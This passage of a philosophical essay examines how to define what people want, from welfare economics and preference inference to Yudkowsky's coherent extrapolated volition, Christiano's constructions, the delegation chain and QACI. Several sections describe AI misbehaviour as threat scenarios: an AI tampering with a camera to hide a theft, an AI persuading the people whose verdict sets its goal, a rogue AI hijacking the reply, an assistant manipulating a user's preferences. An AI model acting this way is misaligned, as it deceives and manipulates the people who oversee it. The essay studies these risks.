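Hausman's position is less exposed to the critique. Infante and colleagues acknowledge in their reply to him, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. He thinks people's preferences are usually good evidence of what benefits them, not that satisfying preferences is itself what makes a life go well. An economist with this view can disregard a choice made in confusion as poor evidence, without supposing that a true preference lies behind it. But to judge which of two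 conflicting choices is better evidence, Hausman needs some other way to find out what benefits the person, and for the mug or the cake it is hard to think of one.

Bernheim and Rangel instead hold that choices should guide a planner because they are choices, not because they reveal something deeper. They therefore don't need to assume an inner agent, and they can leave the mug's value undecided between $3.12 and $7.12. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim proposed revised premises for welfare economics that he thinks remain sound despite the findings about inconsistent choice. The critique is more of a problem for Goldin and Reck when they estimate the preferences of people who follow the default, because they assume that each of those people has a preference.

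Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Beck argues that the structural notion can explain the point of purification without assuming an inner rational agent. An economist could then hold Joe's attitudes to a standard of coherence without claiming that any part of Joe already meets it. This seems to avoid the implausible psychology. But two valuations of the mug are coherent if they match, and they could match at $3.12, $7.12 or any price in between. The student's other attitudes may narrow the range, for instance if she thinks that nobody should pay more than $4 for a mug. If they don't, the economist has to pick a price or leave it open.

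### Opposite goals that fit the same behaviour

A researcher with much more data might hope to separate what people want from the errors they make. This is a practical problem in artificial intelligence, where many systems infer a person's goals from what she does. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common model. It gives each option c a utility U(c), a number for how much the person wants it, and assumes that

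P(c) is proportional to exp(β × U(c)).

The number β measures how reliably she picks what she wants. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the option she wants most.

Suppose an employee's utility is 2 for enrolling in a pension and 1 for not enrolling, and β is 1. She will enrol with a probability of about 73%. If the utilities are instead −2 and −1 and β is −1, the products β × U(c) are the same, so she is still about 73% likely to enrol. But under this second description, she would rather not have a pension and tends to pick what she doesn't want. The two descriptions predict the same probabilities for every choice, so no amount of data on her behaviour could show which is correct.

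In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general result of this kind. Let R be a person's goals and let p be her way of turning goals into behaviour, including all her biases. What an observer sees is p(R). Now define another way of turning goals into behaviour, q, which reverses the goals it receives and then does what p would do:

q(R) = p(−R), and therefore q(−R) = p(R).

A person with goals −R and method q behaves exactly like a person with goals R and method p. If p is rational, q is *anti-rational*, meaning that a person who uses it does as badly as possible at achieving their goals.

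Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest theory, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well, doesn't help here. If we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses a theory, the anti-rational theory needs only a couple of extra instructions to change the signs. That difference stays the same however complicated the person is, and in some programming languages the anti-rational theory would have the shorter program. On a third theory, the employee is perfectly rational and wants a pension if and only if having one is the default. This theory may well be simpler than the sensible one, because it only has to describe what she does, while the sensible one also has to identify which parts of her behaviour are errors.

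The theorem shows that we can't rule out that people are anti-rational just by observing their behaviour and favouring simple theories. It gives no reason to believe that they are, and nobody seriously does. The obvious argument from evolution doesn't settle the matter either. A creature that avoided food would soon die, but one that wanted to starve and always did the opposite of what it wanted would eat as well as any other. Asking people what they want adds evidence, but speaking is behaviour too, and someone who does the opposite of what she wants might also say the opposite.

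A researcher can rule out anti-rationality by assuming that people get what they want more often than they would by chance. In the common model, this means β is above zero. Goldin and Reck's third assumption does the same for employees who choose consistently. Without it, those who always enrol might all dislike the pension, and the proportion of consistent employees who prefer enrolment could be 20% instead of 80%. Almost everyone will accept the assumption, but it is much too weak to show what Joe wants for lunch, because people can do better than chance in general and still choose wrongly when offered cake.

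Later work has looked for stronger assumptions. Researchers can build a list of known biases into the model, but it will mistake any bias missing from the list for a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that Rohin Shah and others proposed in 2019 that a system should learn people's biases along with their preferences. They object that unless the system assumes some limit on the kinds of error people can make, nothing ensures that it will learn the right ones. One way to set such a limit would be to observe people's errors in tasks where everybody agrees on the goal, such as finding the cheapest of several otherwise identical tariffs, and to assume that they make similar errors elsewhere.

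Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a limit based on *resource rationality*, the idea that people make good use of their limited time and thought. On this view, an employee who keeps the default may be sensibly saving effort on a decision that matters little to her. The idea also rules out anti-rational people, since working out the best option and then taking the worst saves no effort. It is plausible and makes testable predictions, for instance that people follow defaults less when more is at stake. But researchers who use it must assume that people are reasonably good at pursuing their goals in order to interpret their behaviour, so that assumption still can't come from behaviour alone. And some people ignore the pension form even when a great deal is at stake for them.

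### Preferences made in the asking

Bernheim and Rangel take no position on whether there are preferences behind people's choices. Goldin and Reck, like many researchers who infer goals from behaviour, assume that people have preferences before anyone asks about them. Many psychologists think that people often work out what they prefer only when they have to answer, and use whatever the question brings to mind. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research of this kind. People's preferences can depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose between two things, rate them or put a price on them. Suppose Ana picks a small flat with a garden over a larger one without, but offers more money for the larger flat. Choosing may have made her think about how she would spend her days, and pricing may have made her think about what flats sell for. If she had no ranking of the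 flats beforehand, neither answer misreports one.

Choosing can also change what a person wants afterwards. Kanwal and Tran cite studies in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mainly when their earlier preference was weak or uncertain. This is a problem for anyone who treats consistency as a sign of a real preference. An employee who is enrolled in a savings plan by default may come to think of herself as a saver and stay enrolled whatever the firm does next. Her later choices will be consistent, but she might have consistently chosen not to save if the default had been different.

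These findings don't show that people make up all their preferences on the spot. A student whose price for a mug varies between $3 and $7 would take $700 over the mug without hesitating. In Bernheim and Rangel's terms, the $700 is unambiguously better, even if the student has never thought about the price of a mug. People probably often have rough limits on their answer already and construct only the rest when someone asks. Those limits are enough for many practical purposes, but they don't settle Ana's choice between the house and the flat.

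Kanwal and Tran argue that the AI systems people use every day influence what they notice and come to want, so a system designed only to satisfy its users' preferences could succeed by making those users easy to satisfy. They propose that developers should instead try to govern how preferences change over time, so that the changes are coherent, well informed, free of manipulation, and endorsed by users on reflection. The proposal is a framework without experimental support, and developers would need to define each condition before applying it, which would raise the difficulties in defining manipulation again.

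Suppose Ana discusses the move with an AI assistant most evenings for a year, and by the end she chooses the flat whichever option is the default and however the question is worded. Bernheim and Rangel's relation would rank the flat above the house if we counted only her recent choices. But those choices would be the same whether the assistant had helped her see what she cared about or had gradually talked her into wanting the flat.

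## Defining the answer by a hypothetical process of reflection

If someone asks Ana what she wants after her year with the assistant, the answer comes from a person shaped by those conversations. The questioner could instead define the right answer as what Ana would conclude after an ideal year of reflection, whether or not she ever has one. This definition can specify an answer that nobody can work out. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares one such proposal to a statement about the number of primes below 2^(2^100), a number that is easy to define but very hard to compute.

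The most detailed proposals come from people working on what goal to give an AI that is much more capable than its makers. If the makers wrote down a list of goals and left something out, the AI might pursue the list at the expense of everything else people care about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *indirect normativity* for the alternative, which is to specify a way of finding the goal. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a simple version in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*. The utility of a possible world w, a number for how good it is, is

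U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection.

Christiano suggests that judging actions may be easier than judging worlds, since a person might have to change a lot before she could understand a whole possible world. The process also only needs to be as wise as the AI, because consequences that the AI can't foresee can't affect what it does.

The intended respondent is now the person at the end of the process, and her answer is constitutive because it defines U. To complete the definition, a designer has to specify who enters the process, in what setting, for how long and with what help, and how the AI should interpret the result.

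### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he mistakenly believes the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, and Yudkowsky calls the sense in which Fred wants box B his *volition*. Only one of Fred's beliefs needs correcting here. If the question were how to design an AI, he would need years of education, and different possible future Freds would probably give different answers.

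The process includes everyone alive. The AI models each person's mind in as much detail as it needs and estimates what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. For example, Yudkowsky says the AI might estimate what someone's opinion would be after gaining new knowledge, thinking for a year, or growing up for fifty more years.

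Yudkowsky explains the wish to be a better person with the example of Fred, who plans to kill a man called Steve. Fred says he is doing it to protect people, but the AI can see that he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. He would be horrified by the plan if he hated less, so the AI doesn't count the plan as part of his volition. Yudkowsky includes the last condition, about growing up together, because he doesn't want to know what someone would become alone in a "padded cell". He thinks contact with other people helps make people kinder.

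Three quantities affect how the AI interprets the result. *Spread* is how unpredictable an extrapolated answer is, *muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. Ana's answer about the house would have a lot of spread if her reflection could easily end in either "yes" or "no". It would be muddled if she would regret her choice whether she moved or stayed. The distance would be short if she would agree as soon as someone explained the answer to her.

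The AI acts where many people's extrapolated wishes agree and few people strongly object. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. Where people's wishes diverge, the AI leaves options open. If their wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

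The process is only a starting point, mainly for working out what humanity would want to replace it with, which might not be an AI. Yudkowsky also says that the result has no moral authority over him, and that he would have no duty to change his mind if he disagreed with it. Yet he writes that the best he can do is take the answer he would give under the four improvements and call it the right one. The two remarks may be consistent if the process determines what a powerful AI should do but leaves people free to keep arguing about what is right.

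### One simulated person and an unlimited computer

Yudkowsky describes what the process should achieve but not how to carry it out. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define the process exactly. His definition starts with scans of one person's brain and defines the person as the model that a search through possible models would find to explain the scans. The simulated person sits at a terminal connected to a computer with unlimited speed and memory. She can take as long as she likes, but her only help is what she can program, which could include copies of herself, simulations of other people, or a simulated Earth.

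The process ends by outputting a number, which the AI tries to maximize. This works as a goal because the people in the process can simulate the AI and set the number based on what it does.

The AI only has to make good guesses about the outcome of the process, without running it, as people can. For example, we can be fairly confident, without simulating anyone's brain, that a decent person who thought for centuries would not end up in favour of torture.

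Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precise description of a goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he didn't think it was an adequate solution. In a post, *formalizing value extrapolation*, he added that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that an exact definition would help people state their objections concretely.

One reader of the post imagined replacing the brain scans in the definition with a coded version that only an enormous search could decode. The definition would still pick out the same person, and we would still expect her to oppose torture, but an AI that had only the definition couldn't work this out. The reader suspected that ordinary brain scans might be almost as uninformative to an AI with realistic computing power. Another reader worried that the AI might use up the real world's resources trying to calculate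 what the simulated person would say.

### A chain of one-day judgements

Christiano later said this kind of difficulty was his main reason for trying something else. An AI could be capable enough to gain power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition. He also worried, to a lesser degree, that the simulated person would be very unlike anyone alive and might therefore reach conclusions that were bad or just different from ours.

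The newer proposal appears in work on how to get an AI to report what it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Some plans it considers would tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appeared to be there after a thief had taken it. To predict what the camera would show, the AI would have to account for the tampering. If people could get an honest answer to "Is the diamond still there?", they could reject those plans.

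Honest answers from an AI are enough for a person to judge tomorrow, but not the distant future, which may contain things that people today have no concepts for. In the delegation chain that Christiano and colleagues sketch, an actual person considers what might happen to her over the next 24 hours and questions the AI about it. From the people who might exist at the end of that day, she then chooses the one she would most like to take over from her. She will usually choose a version of herself, but she can choose someone else if she is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely. Whoever she chooses does the same for the next day.

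Everyone in the chain lives an ordinary life under the AI's protection. After many handovers, they should have learnt enough to form opinions about the distant future, and the AI uses its estimate of those opinions to decide what to do now. Christiano thinks this should be easier for an AI than the 2012 version, because it has to predict how people much like those alive today would react and what would happen in the world, and it would need to predict the latter anyway to gain power.

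### Ana's first three handovers

Suppose an AI of this kind manages Ana's affairs, and on Monday a buyer makes a good offer for her house. The AI describes three ways Tuesday could go, rather than asking her whether moving would be best. She could spend the day with her son, who would exaggerate how dangerous the stairs are. She could visit his town, see the flat and be home in time for a good night's sleep. Or she could accept the offer at once and start packing. Ana asks whether anyone would lie to her, how tired she would be and whether she would still own the house that evening. She then picks the second option, leaving the decision about the house to herself as she will be after seeing the flat.

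On Tuesday evening, Ana knows that the flat's kitchen is too small for her table. The AI tells her that on Wednesday she could either go through the figures again or spend the day with the neighbour who depends on her. She thinks she understands the figures well enough, so she leaves the decision to the version of herself who has spent the day with the neighbour.

By Wednesday evening, that Ana has learned that she will have a minor operation the next morning, and she expects painkillers to cloud her judgement all day. She therefore hands over to her friend Ruth. She hopes Ruth will hand back to her on Friday, but the chain doesn't require Ruth to do so.

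After three handovers, nobody has said whether Ana should move. One version of Tuesday will really happen, but the buyer wants a reply on Monday, so the AI has to predict these choices and hundreds of later ones. If it can't tell what the last people in the chain would want, it should probably decline the offer or ask for more time, since a sale is hard to undo.

Ana only has to compare a few possible people, all much like her, by asking plain questions about their day. She doesn't have to describe an ideal state of mind. This is much easier than imagining herself with full information, although she still has to decide what makes the Ana of one Tuesday more trustworthy than the Ana of another.

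### Replaying one day with a different question

The *question-answer counterfactual interval*, or QACI, is a day in someone's past. A program creates a large file of random data, a gigabyte in one version, and shows it to the user. She thinks about it for a day and sends back her own file. The AI starts working only after that. Its goal depends on what she would have sent back if the first file had contained something else, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions.

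The random data work like an address. Another gigabyte file with exactly the same contents is very unlikely to exist anywhere by chance, so a description that finds this file also finds the user on that day. Leake and Persson, of an organisation called Orthogonal, set out the procedure mathematically:

1. Consider the possible universes that a computer could simulate, and find the places where the random file appears. Other data recorded before and after the file was made help to identify the right one.
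2. Replace the file with a new question of the same length and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Follow that universe forward and look for a reply marked with a code calculated from the new question and the reply together.
4. Read the reply as a piece of mathematics that gives each of the AI's possible actions a score between 0 and 1.

There will be more than one candidate for the right universe and file, so the procedure combines the scores from all of them, by averaging or by a kind of bargaining. The AI then chooses an action that it expects to score well.

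A day is too short for the user to work out what an AI should do with the world, so her reply can be a formula that includes another question to herself, along with her notes. In the next imagined version of the day, she reads the notes, adds to them and can ask again.

| Proposal | Who enters the process | Setting | Time and help | How the AI reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Everyone alive, from models of their minds | Growing up further with other people | As much as the extrapolation needs, with more knowledge and faster thinking | It acts where wishes agree and leaves options open elsewhere |
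| Christiano's 2012 construction | One person, from brain scans | A terminal with an unlimited computer | No fixed limit, with any help she can program | It tries to raise the number that comes out |
| Delegation chain | An actual person today | Ordinary life, protected by the AI | One day per handover, with honest answers from the AI | It follows the opinions that later people in the chain would form |
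| Question-answer counterfactual interval | A past user, from a file of random data | The room she was in that day | One day per question, with notes from earlier versions of the day | It treats the reply as a score for each action |

### A bad moment to start from

If Ana has a migraine on the day of the question-answer interval, she has it every time the AI imagines that day. She can leave herself notes, but she can't wait until she feels better. One suggested safeguard is to send 1,000 slightly different questions to 1,000 imagined copies of her and ignore any reply that is missing or garbled. This would deal with accidents that affect only a few copies, such as coffee spilt on a keyboard, but not with the migraine, which all the copies have. Similarly, collecting more labels doesn't help when the same share of raters is strained. Using several days or several people would help more, and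 the proposal allows for both.

The 2012 construction also starts from one moment but doesn't keep returning to it. If Ana was exhausted when someone scanned her brain, her simulated self could presumably recover, and her son would not be there to pressure her. But if he had already made her feel guilty about living far from her grandchildren, her simulated self would start out with that guilt.

Coherent extrapolated volition depends less on any one moment. It covers everyone and counts only the desires that people would want it to count. Ana might well want it to exclude a "yes" that she said to please her son. But if a patient with anorexia values being thin and wants that value to count, it would count too.

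It is also hard to extrapolate the wishes of people who can't yet reflect on them, or no longer can. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old's mind may contain nothing that aims at becoming an adult human, and that people with Alzheimer's disease might not want what others would call a rescue. He would leave such cases to the extrapolated wishes of humanity as a whole. If those wishes settled whether doctors should treat Margo, neither her earlier directive nor her present contentment would decide the matter alone.

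In the delegation chain, an exhausted Ana only has to see that she will think better after a night's sleep, and most exhausted people can. Coercion is more dangerous, because if her son threatens to stop visiting unless she delegates to him, she may do so, and he then chooses the next delegate. The AI could warn her about what he would do with the power, but to set her choice aside it would need a further rule, based on an account of coercion.

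### Isolation and enhancement

One reader of *formalizing value extrapolation* asked Christiano to imagine kidnapping someone and shutting them in a box until they had answered a moral question. After ten years the prisoner might be mentally ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would probably begin by making herself a very pleasant place to live and creating a community to work with. This would help with loneliness, but she would have to choose her companions and surroundings before doing much of the reflection meant to make her wise.

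Christiano himself raised another problem. A person who found herself at an infinitely powerful computer would realise she was hypothetical, and he thought that in her place he would change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter. Another reader suggested that if people's real values turned out to be partly selfish, the simulated people might tell the AI to look after them instead of us. A simulated Ana who was asked what is good for Ana could then answer sincerely but mean herself, not the real Ana.

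The chain is meant to avoid this by keeping everyone in ordinary life. Ideally, no one in it could tell from their surroundings that the AI was using their opinion to define its goal. They would only say what they wanted for their own future. Christiano doubts that this can work completely. Suppose an Ana late in the chain realises that the AI made a serious mistake years earlier. If she reports it, the AI will choose a different course at the beginning, and her version of the future will never happen. She therefore has a reason to say she is happy with how things went.

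The user in the question-answer interval has no such uncertainty about her situation. She knows that the real file contained random data, so when she opens one that contains a sensible question, she can tell that she is in an imagined version of the day. But she is in a familiar room, and one day gives her values little time to change. The short time also limits what she can learn. After 365 questions, Ana could have a year's worth of notes but only a day to absorb them. The actual Ana lived in the house through every season while she thought about it, and notes would convey that experience poorly.

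Coherent extrapolated volition allows people to change much more. Yudkowsky first wanted the AI to trust distant versions of people less when they recommended something than when they warned against it. Suppose there was an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Within two days he had decided to include such rules at the start only if they didn't make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first version, as he feared they would.

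He recommends a much stricter limit for people who want to help each other. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to the friend, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of interfering. Ana's son would have to accept her "no", even if he was sure she would thank him later.

### Early errors

In the 2012 construction, a small mistake at the terminal could ruin the whole process. If the simulated person starts a program that never stops, the process may never produce a number. Christiano suggested cancelling any program that ran for too long, perhaps a million years. But people in the process would eventually need to run programs of any length, so he didn't think a complete safeguard was possible. Readers also suggested less dramatic failures. The first person might create an attractive companion and put off the task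 indefinitely, or an early choice about her surroundings might change what she wanted from then on.

Each handover in the delegation chain is unlikely to go badly wrong, but there are many of them. Suppose that each has a 99.9% chance of preserving what matters to Ana, that errors are independent and that nobody later in the chain corrects them. The chance of no errors is then 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%, over a year of daily handovers, and about 3% over ten years.

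These figures are too pessimistic if later people notice and correct the errors. But people can correct only the changes they see as errors. If Ana cares slightly less about her neighbour each day, she may have good reason each day to trust the next day's Ana, and the last Ana may feel she has nothing to correct. Christiano accepts that almost any approach has a problem if people come to regret something about their own early thinking.

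Yudkowsky puts the most effort into keeping mistakes reversible. An AI that gave each person their own extrapolated wish would have no way to revise the rules for how those wishes affect one another. He prefers to start with humanity's joint wishes, because people could later move from a joint process to an individual one but not back. He also considers appointing a *Last Judge*, who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and could only approve it or stop the AI.

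The judge might stop a good outcome. As he points out, many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and even most opponents of slavery would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. A judge today might be just as wrong about a better future. The judge's predictable mistakes are the reason for extrapolating, so the judge isn't an obvious person to check the result.

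Yudkowsky also sees a real possibility that most people's extrapolated wishes would be selfish. If 80% of humanity had such wishes, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refuses to prevent this by adjusting the process, because the programmers would then be choosing the outcome. They could switch the process off and try another design, and he suggests allowing about three attempts. If they tried sixteen designs and kept their favourite, he thinks they would in effect be choosing the outcome. He also accepts that different starting definitions could lead to different outcomes, each best by its own standard. He is content with that as long as all the outcomes are good to live in, but other writers treat such path dependence as a general objection to idealisation.

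### Persuasive material

The AI in the 2012 construction has the goal of making the process output a high number, so it would benefit from persuading the people inside to choose a number that is easy to raise. Readers of *formalizing value extrapolation* suggested that the process should take no input from the AI. But the people inside may simulate the AI to check on it, and the simulated AI could then try to persuade them. The suggested precaution was to wait until they understood enough to simulate the AI safely, though they would have to judge for themselves when that was.

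In the question-answer interval, the user wrote her actual answer before the AI started, so the AI can't have influenced it. Leake and Persson also look for the copy of the file closest in time to the expected one, which makes it harder for someone to take control of the process with a copy made later. But over a long series of imagined days, someone might build a rogue AI that takes over the user's computer and writes the reply. Having a thousand copies of her check one another might not help, since a program that can take over one computer could probably take over the others.

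An extremely persuasive idea could also spread through the notes. In discussion of an informal version of the proposal, its author's only answer was that this seemed unlikely enough to accept. The risk may well be small on any given day, but it could add up if the process includes millions of days.

In the chain, Ana can ask the AI whether anyone will lie to her on Tuesday, and reject any version of the day in which someone does. This protects her from her son's stories about the stairs, provided the AI answers honestly. It protects her less from a persuader who is sincere. Suppose a preacher Ana meets on Tuesday persuades her, over several months, to give up her house and join his community. He never lies to her, and each day she is happy to hand over to the next day's Ana, who will have heard a little more. On Monday she would have been appalled to learn how this would end, but Monday's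 Ana judges only what happens by Tuesday evening.

Yudkowsky expects that his process might leave out some of the ways ideas spread, and wouldn't search for the most appealing trashy television programme. The AI would therefore have to distinguish influences that help people think from those that are merely effective. Yudkowsky would let people's own wishes determine what the extrapolation takes into account. Ana might have asked the AI to leave out the preacher's sermons before she met him, but after listening to him for a few months she would ask it to include them.

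## Whether the choice of conditions can avoid a value judgement

Whoever designs Ana's reflection has to decide whether the preacher's sermons belong in it, and Ana would give opposite instructions before and after hearing them. Questioners ran into similar trouble with the other methods. They needed a baseline to recognise coercion, they learnt nothing by defining good conditions as "whatever it takes" to be right, and they couldn't rule out opposite goals by watching behaviour. The following argument would explain why:

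1. A person's answer varies with their state, so anyone who treats the answer as a standard has to choose conditions.
2. A reason for choosing certain conditions appeals either to the accuracy of the answers people give under them or to something else.
3. When the question is about what is good or right, nobody can check accuracy without already judging what is good or right. If the answer itself makes the thing good, there is nothing for it to be accurate about.
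4. A reason that appeals to something else, such as calm, knowledge or consistency, assumes that this feature gives an answer more authority, and that is a judgement about value.
5. So every choice of conditions for a question of value rests on a value judgement of the kind the questioner wanted from the respondent.

The first two steps are fairly safe, at least for questions on which people's answers vary. The fifth step is stronger than the others support, because it treats two kinds of judgement as one. Someone who says that Ana should see the costs before she decides is judging how she should decide, and may have no opinion on whether she should move. But someone who discounts her guilt about her grandchildren because she owes them nothing has already answered part of the question of whether she should move. The argument therefore has a modest version, in which choosing conditions always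 takes some judgement about how people should decide, and an ambitious one, in which that judgement already favours an answer.

### Enoch's challenge

The third step draws heavily on Enoch's *Why idealize?* (2005), which asks why philosophers who think that people's responses make things valuable should prefer improved responses to actual ones. As Sobel reports the argument, Enoch compares the problem to telling the time. A man who wants to know the time has good reason to put a fresh battery in his watch, because the watch will then be more likely to be right. But if the reading on his watch made it that time, any reading would be right, and he would have no such reason. Likewise, if Ana's answer makes the move good for her, accuracy is no reason to wait until she is rested and well informed.

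Enoch considers another possible reason for idealising, which is that it gives plausible results, for instance about the man who would love pineapple but has never tried it. He grants this for the sake of argument, but says that many theories could fit the same results, so a theory needs something else in its favour. He suspects that philosophers start with actual desires and switch to idealised ones only when the results become embarrassing.

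Another possible reason is Lewis's observation that people who are unsure about an option try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that they do this because they implicitly believe, rightly or wrongly, that some things are valuable regardless of what anyone wants, and that imagination helps to detect them. If so, people treat their informed desires as evidence of this value.

A philosopher can admit that ordinary thinking about value is confused and propose a replacement that keeps the habit of imagining options fully but drops the idea of an independent truth about value. Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't refute such a theory. This is a large concession because, as Sobel points out, Lewis, Brandt and Railton all offered their theories in roughly this spirit.

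### Wanting the option as it really is

Sobel also gives his own reason for idealising. If Ana wants the flat because she imagines a quiet street, and the street is noisy, then in a sense she wants the flat she has imagined rather than the real one. Information corrects the mismatch, so an informed desire is more truly a desire for its object. A person who thinks that wants determine what is good can therefore favour informed wants without supposing that anything is good independently of what people want.

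He illustrates this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers have the person rinse his mouth between flavours, make sure he is equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case the first spoonful tastes of toothpaste. They can do this without knowing his favourite or believing that one flavour is best for him whatever he thinks of it. The precautions are meant to give him an accurate impression of each flavour. Sobel accepts that this means getting some existing facts right, but they are facts about what the options are like, not about their value.

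This is a good answer to Enoch and the clearest counterexample to the ambitious version of the argument. People who disagree about whether Ana should move can agree that she should know about the noise. But the reason covers only information. It doesn't explain why she should be calm or sympathetic, or why her desires should be consistent, except where these things help her see what the options are like. Even the taste test depends on a decision about which experience matters. If the man always eats ice cream straight after brushing his teeth, he should also brush them just before the test.

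Enoch also claims that a theory based on desire should count actual desires unless it has a special reason not to. Railton wanted a person's good to engage that person, and Bernard Williams wanted reasons to be able to explain what people do. Enoch takes both concerns to be about people as they actually are, but Sobel replies that neither has to be. Williams needed only that a reason could motivate someone who deliberated well. If reasons had to motivate people as they are, people would always be moved by the reasons they had. As for Railton's concern, visitors who ask local people where to eat still regard the desire they form after hearing the answer as their own.

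Donald Hubin relies on actual desires in a less extreme way. He counts only what a person wants for its own sake and uses information to work out how to get it. In an example from Williams, a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. On Hubin's view, the man wanted gin all along and was wrong only about what was in the glass. Enoch answers that Hubin, too, needs a reason to count some desires and not others. Sobel takes this to mean that Enoch's default position would give authority even to the desire to drink the petrol, and he doubts that anyone who starts from desires would find that attractive.

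In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch maintained that Sobel had not solved the problem. He repeated his complaint that philosophers who identify normative facts with facts about people's responses rarely let all actual responses count. The complaint still applies to anyone who adds calm or sympathy to the conditions without explaining why. It is weaker against Sobel, who does explain why he favours informed desires. Enoch could ask why a desire that fits its object should have more authority than one that doesn't. Sobel's answer is that it would be much stranger to prefer the desires that fit less well. That is still a judgement about which desires should count, so the modest version of the argument survives, though very few people would reject the judgement.

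Marko Jurjako defends idealisation in *Normative Reasons* by comparing reasons with colours. A thing's colour may depend on how it looks to people without depending on how it looks in bad light, so a property can depend on some responses without depending on all of them. Jurjako also disputes Enoch's claim that people ordinarily assume an independent truth when they talk about reasons. He thinks they assume only that people can get things wrong.

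Both points explain why someone might idealise, but they give little help in choosing the conditions. Any set of conditions makes error possible. Even if the standard were what Ana would say after three glasses of wine, she could be wrong about it when sober. Convention may be enough to settle the conditions for judging colours, but not whether to ask Ana at the funeral or a month later, because the result may determine where she lives.

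Dorsey argues that subjectivism itself requires idealised attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists think. He thinks both critics and defenders have missed that idealisation can play very different roles in a theory. For example, a questioner might improve Ana's knowledge of the flat, or leave it as it is and try to work out which of her conflicting attitudes express what she values. Sobel's reason for adding information supports the first approach but not the second, which would need a separate defence.

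### What the facts leave open

In a 2021 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked what could determine which idealisation is right. He considered three possibilities: the facts, the attitudes a person has now, and the attitudes they would have after being idealised.

Carlsmith first describes an easy case, an imaginary robot called Clippy with the goal "maximise paperclips" written into its code. An engineer can give Clippy more knowledge and then check that the goal hasn't changed. But an engineer who can read the goal doesn't need to idealise Clippy to find out what it is. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such line of code, only a tangle of habits, beliefs and desires, and that idealising is meant to produce a definite set of values from it. On this view, the result determines what the person's "real" values are, so nobody can check the result against them.

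Full information seems the most neutral condition because it leaves a person nothing more to learn, but a being who knew everything might need a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith imagines such a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", whose favourite world is full of tiny mirrors bouncing light around in complicated patterns. Galaxy Joe says that the patterns are a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz, and that the closest short answer to whether they are conscious is no. The ordinary Joe can create either this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious that Joe can't understand, or he may have become a kind of alien. Joe can't find out which by learning more, because that is the process that would turn him into galaxy Joe.

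Carlsmith also describes a case that doesn't depend on the size of the brain. An altruist finds out that a certain novel, which contains no false claims or errors of logic, would turn her into an egoist. She would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel and an insight afterwards. One test for brainwashing, which he discussed with Carl Shulman, is whether the method would have worked whatever its content. A speaker who can persuade people of anything is a poor guide. But people also grow attached to whichever town they are brought up in, and few would dismiss that attachment as brainwashing. The novel would not count as brainwashing under this test if it worked only because of what it says about egoism.

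The order in which a person learns things can matter too. A small model shows how this path dependence could arise even if Ana has every experience in the end. Let w be the weight she gives to living near her family, from 0 (she cares only about independence) to 1 (she cares only about closeness). Suppose each summer with her grandchildren moves w halfway towards 1, and each winter alone in her house moves it halfway towards 0.

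| Order | Start | After the first season | After the second season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, then winter | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Winter, then summer | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

Ana has the same two experiences in both cases, but she leans towards independence in the first and closeness in the second. More experience doesn't remove the difference. If she keeps alternating and stops after equal numbers of summers and winters, w approaches 1/3 if she started with a summer and 2/3 if she started with a winter.

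The order would not matter if Ana gave equal weight to her starting view and to every season since. The average would then be 0.5 after one summer and one winter, whichever came first. So path dependence isn't inevitable, and how much of it real people show is an empirical question. But the facts about summers and winters don't determine whether she should give recent seasons more weight. She might think they deserve more because she remembers them better, or she might think she should correct for the vividness of those memories.

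Carlsmith doubts that Ana should prefer a simple set of values just because simple theories have done well in physics, where people can check their answers. Simplicity is useful in physics if the truth there tends to be simple, but someone who thinks that values depend on her own attitudes has no independent truth to find. She may still use simplicity as a guide because she likes it, but that reason comes from her own attitudes.

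### Present attitudes

If the facts don't determine which procedure to use, Ana could choose one herself. She might ask to decide after a good night's sleep, with the figures in front of her and her son out of the house. This respects her and often works. Yudkowsky's proposal relies on the same idea when it refers to the people we wish we were.

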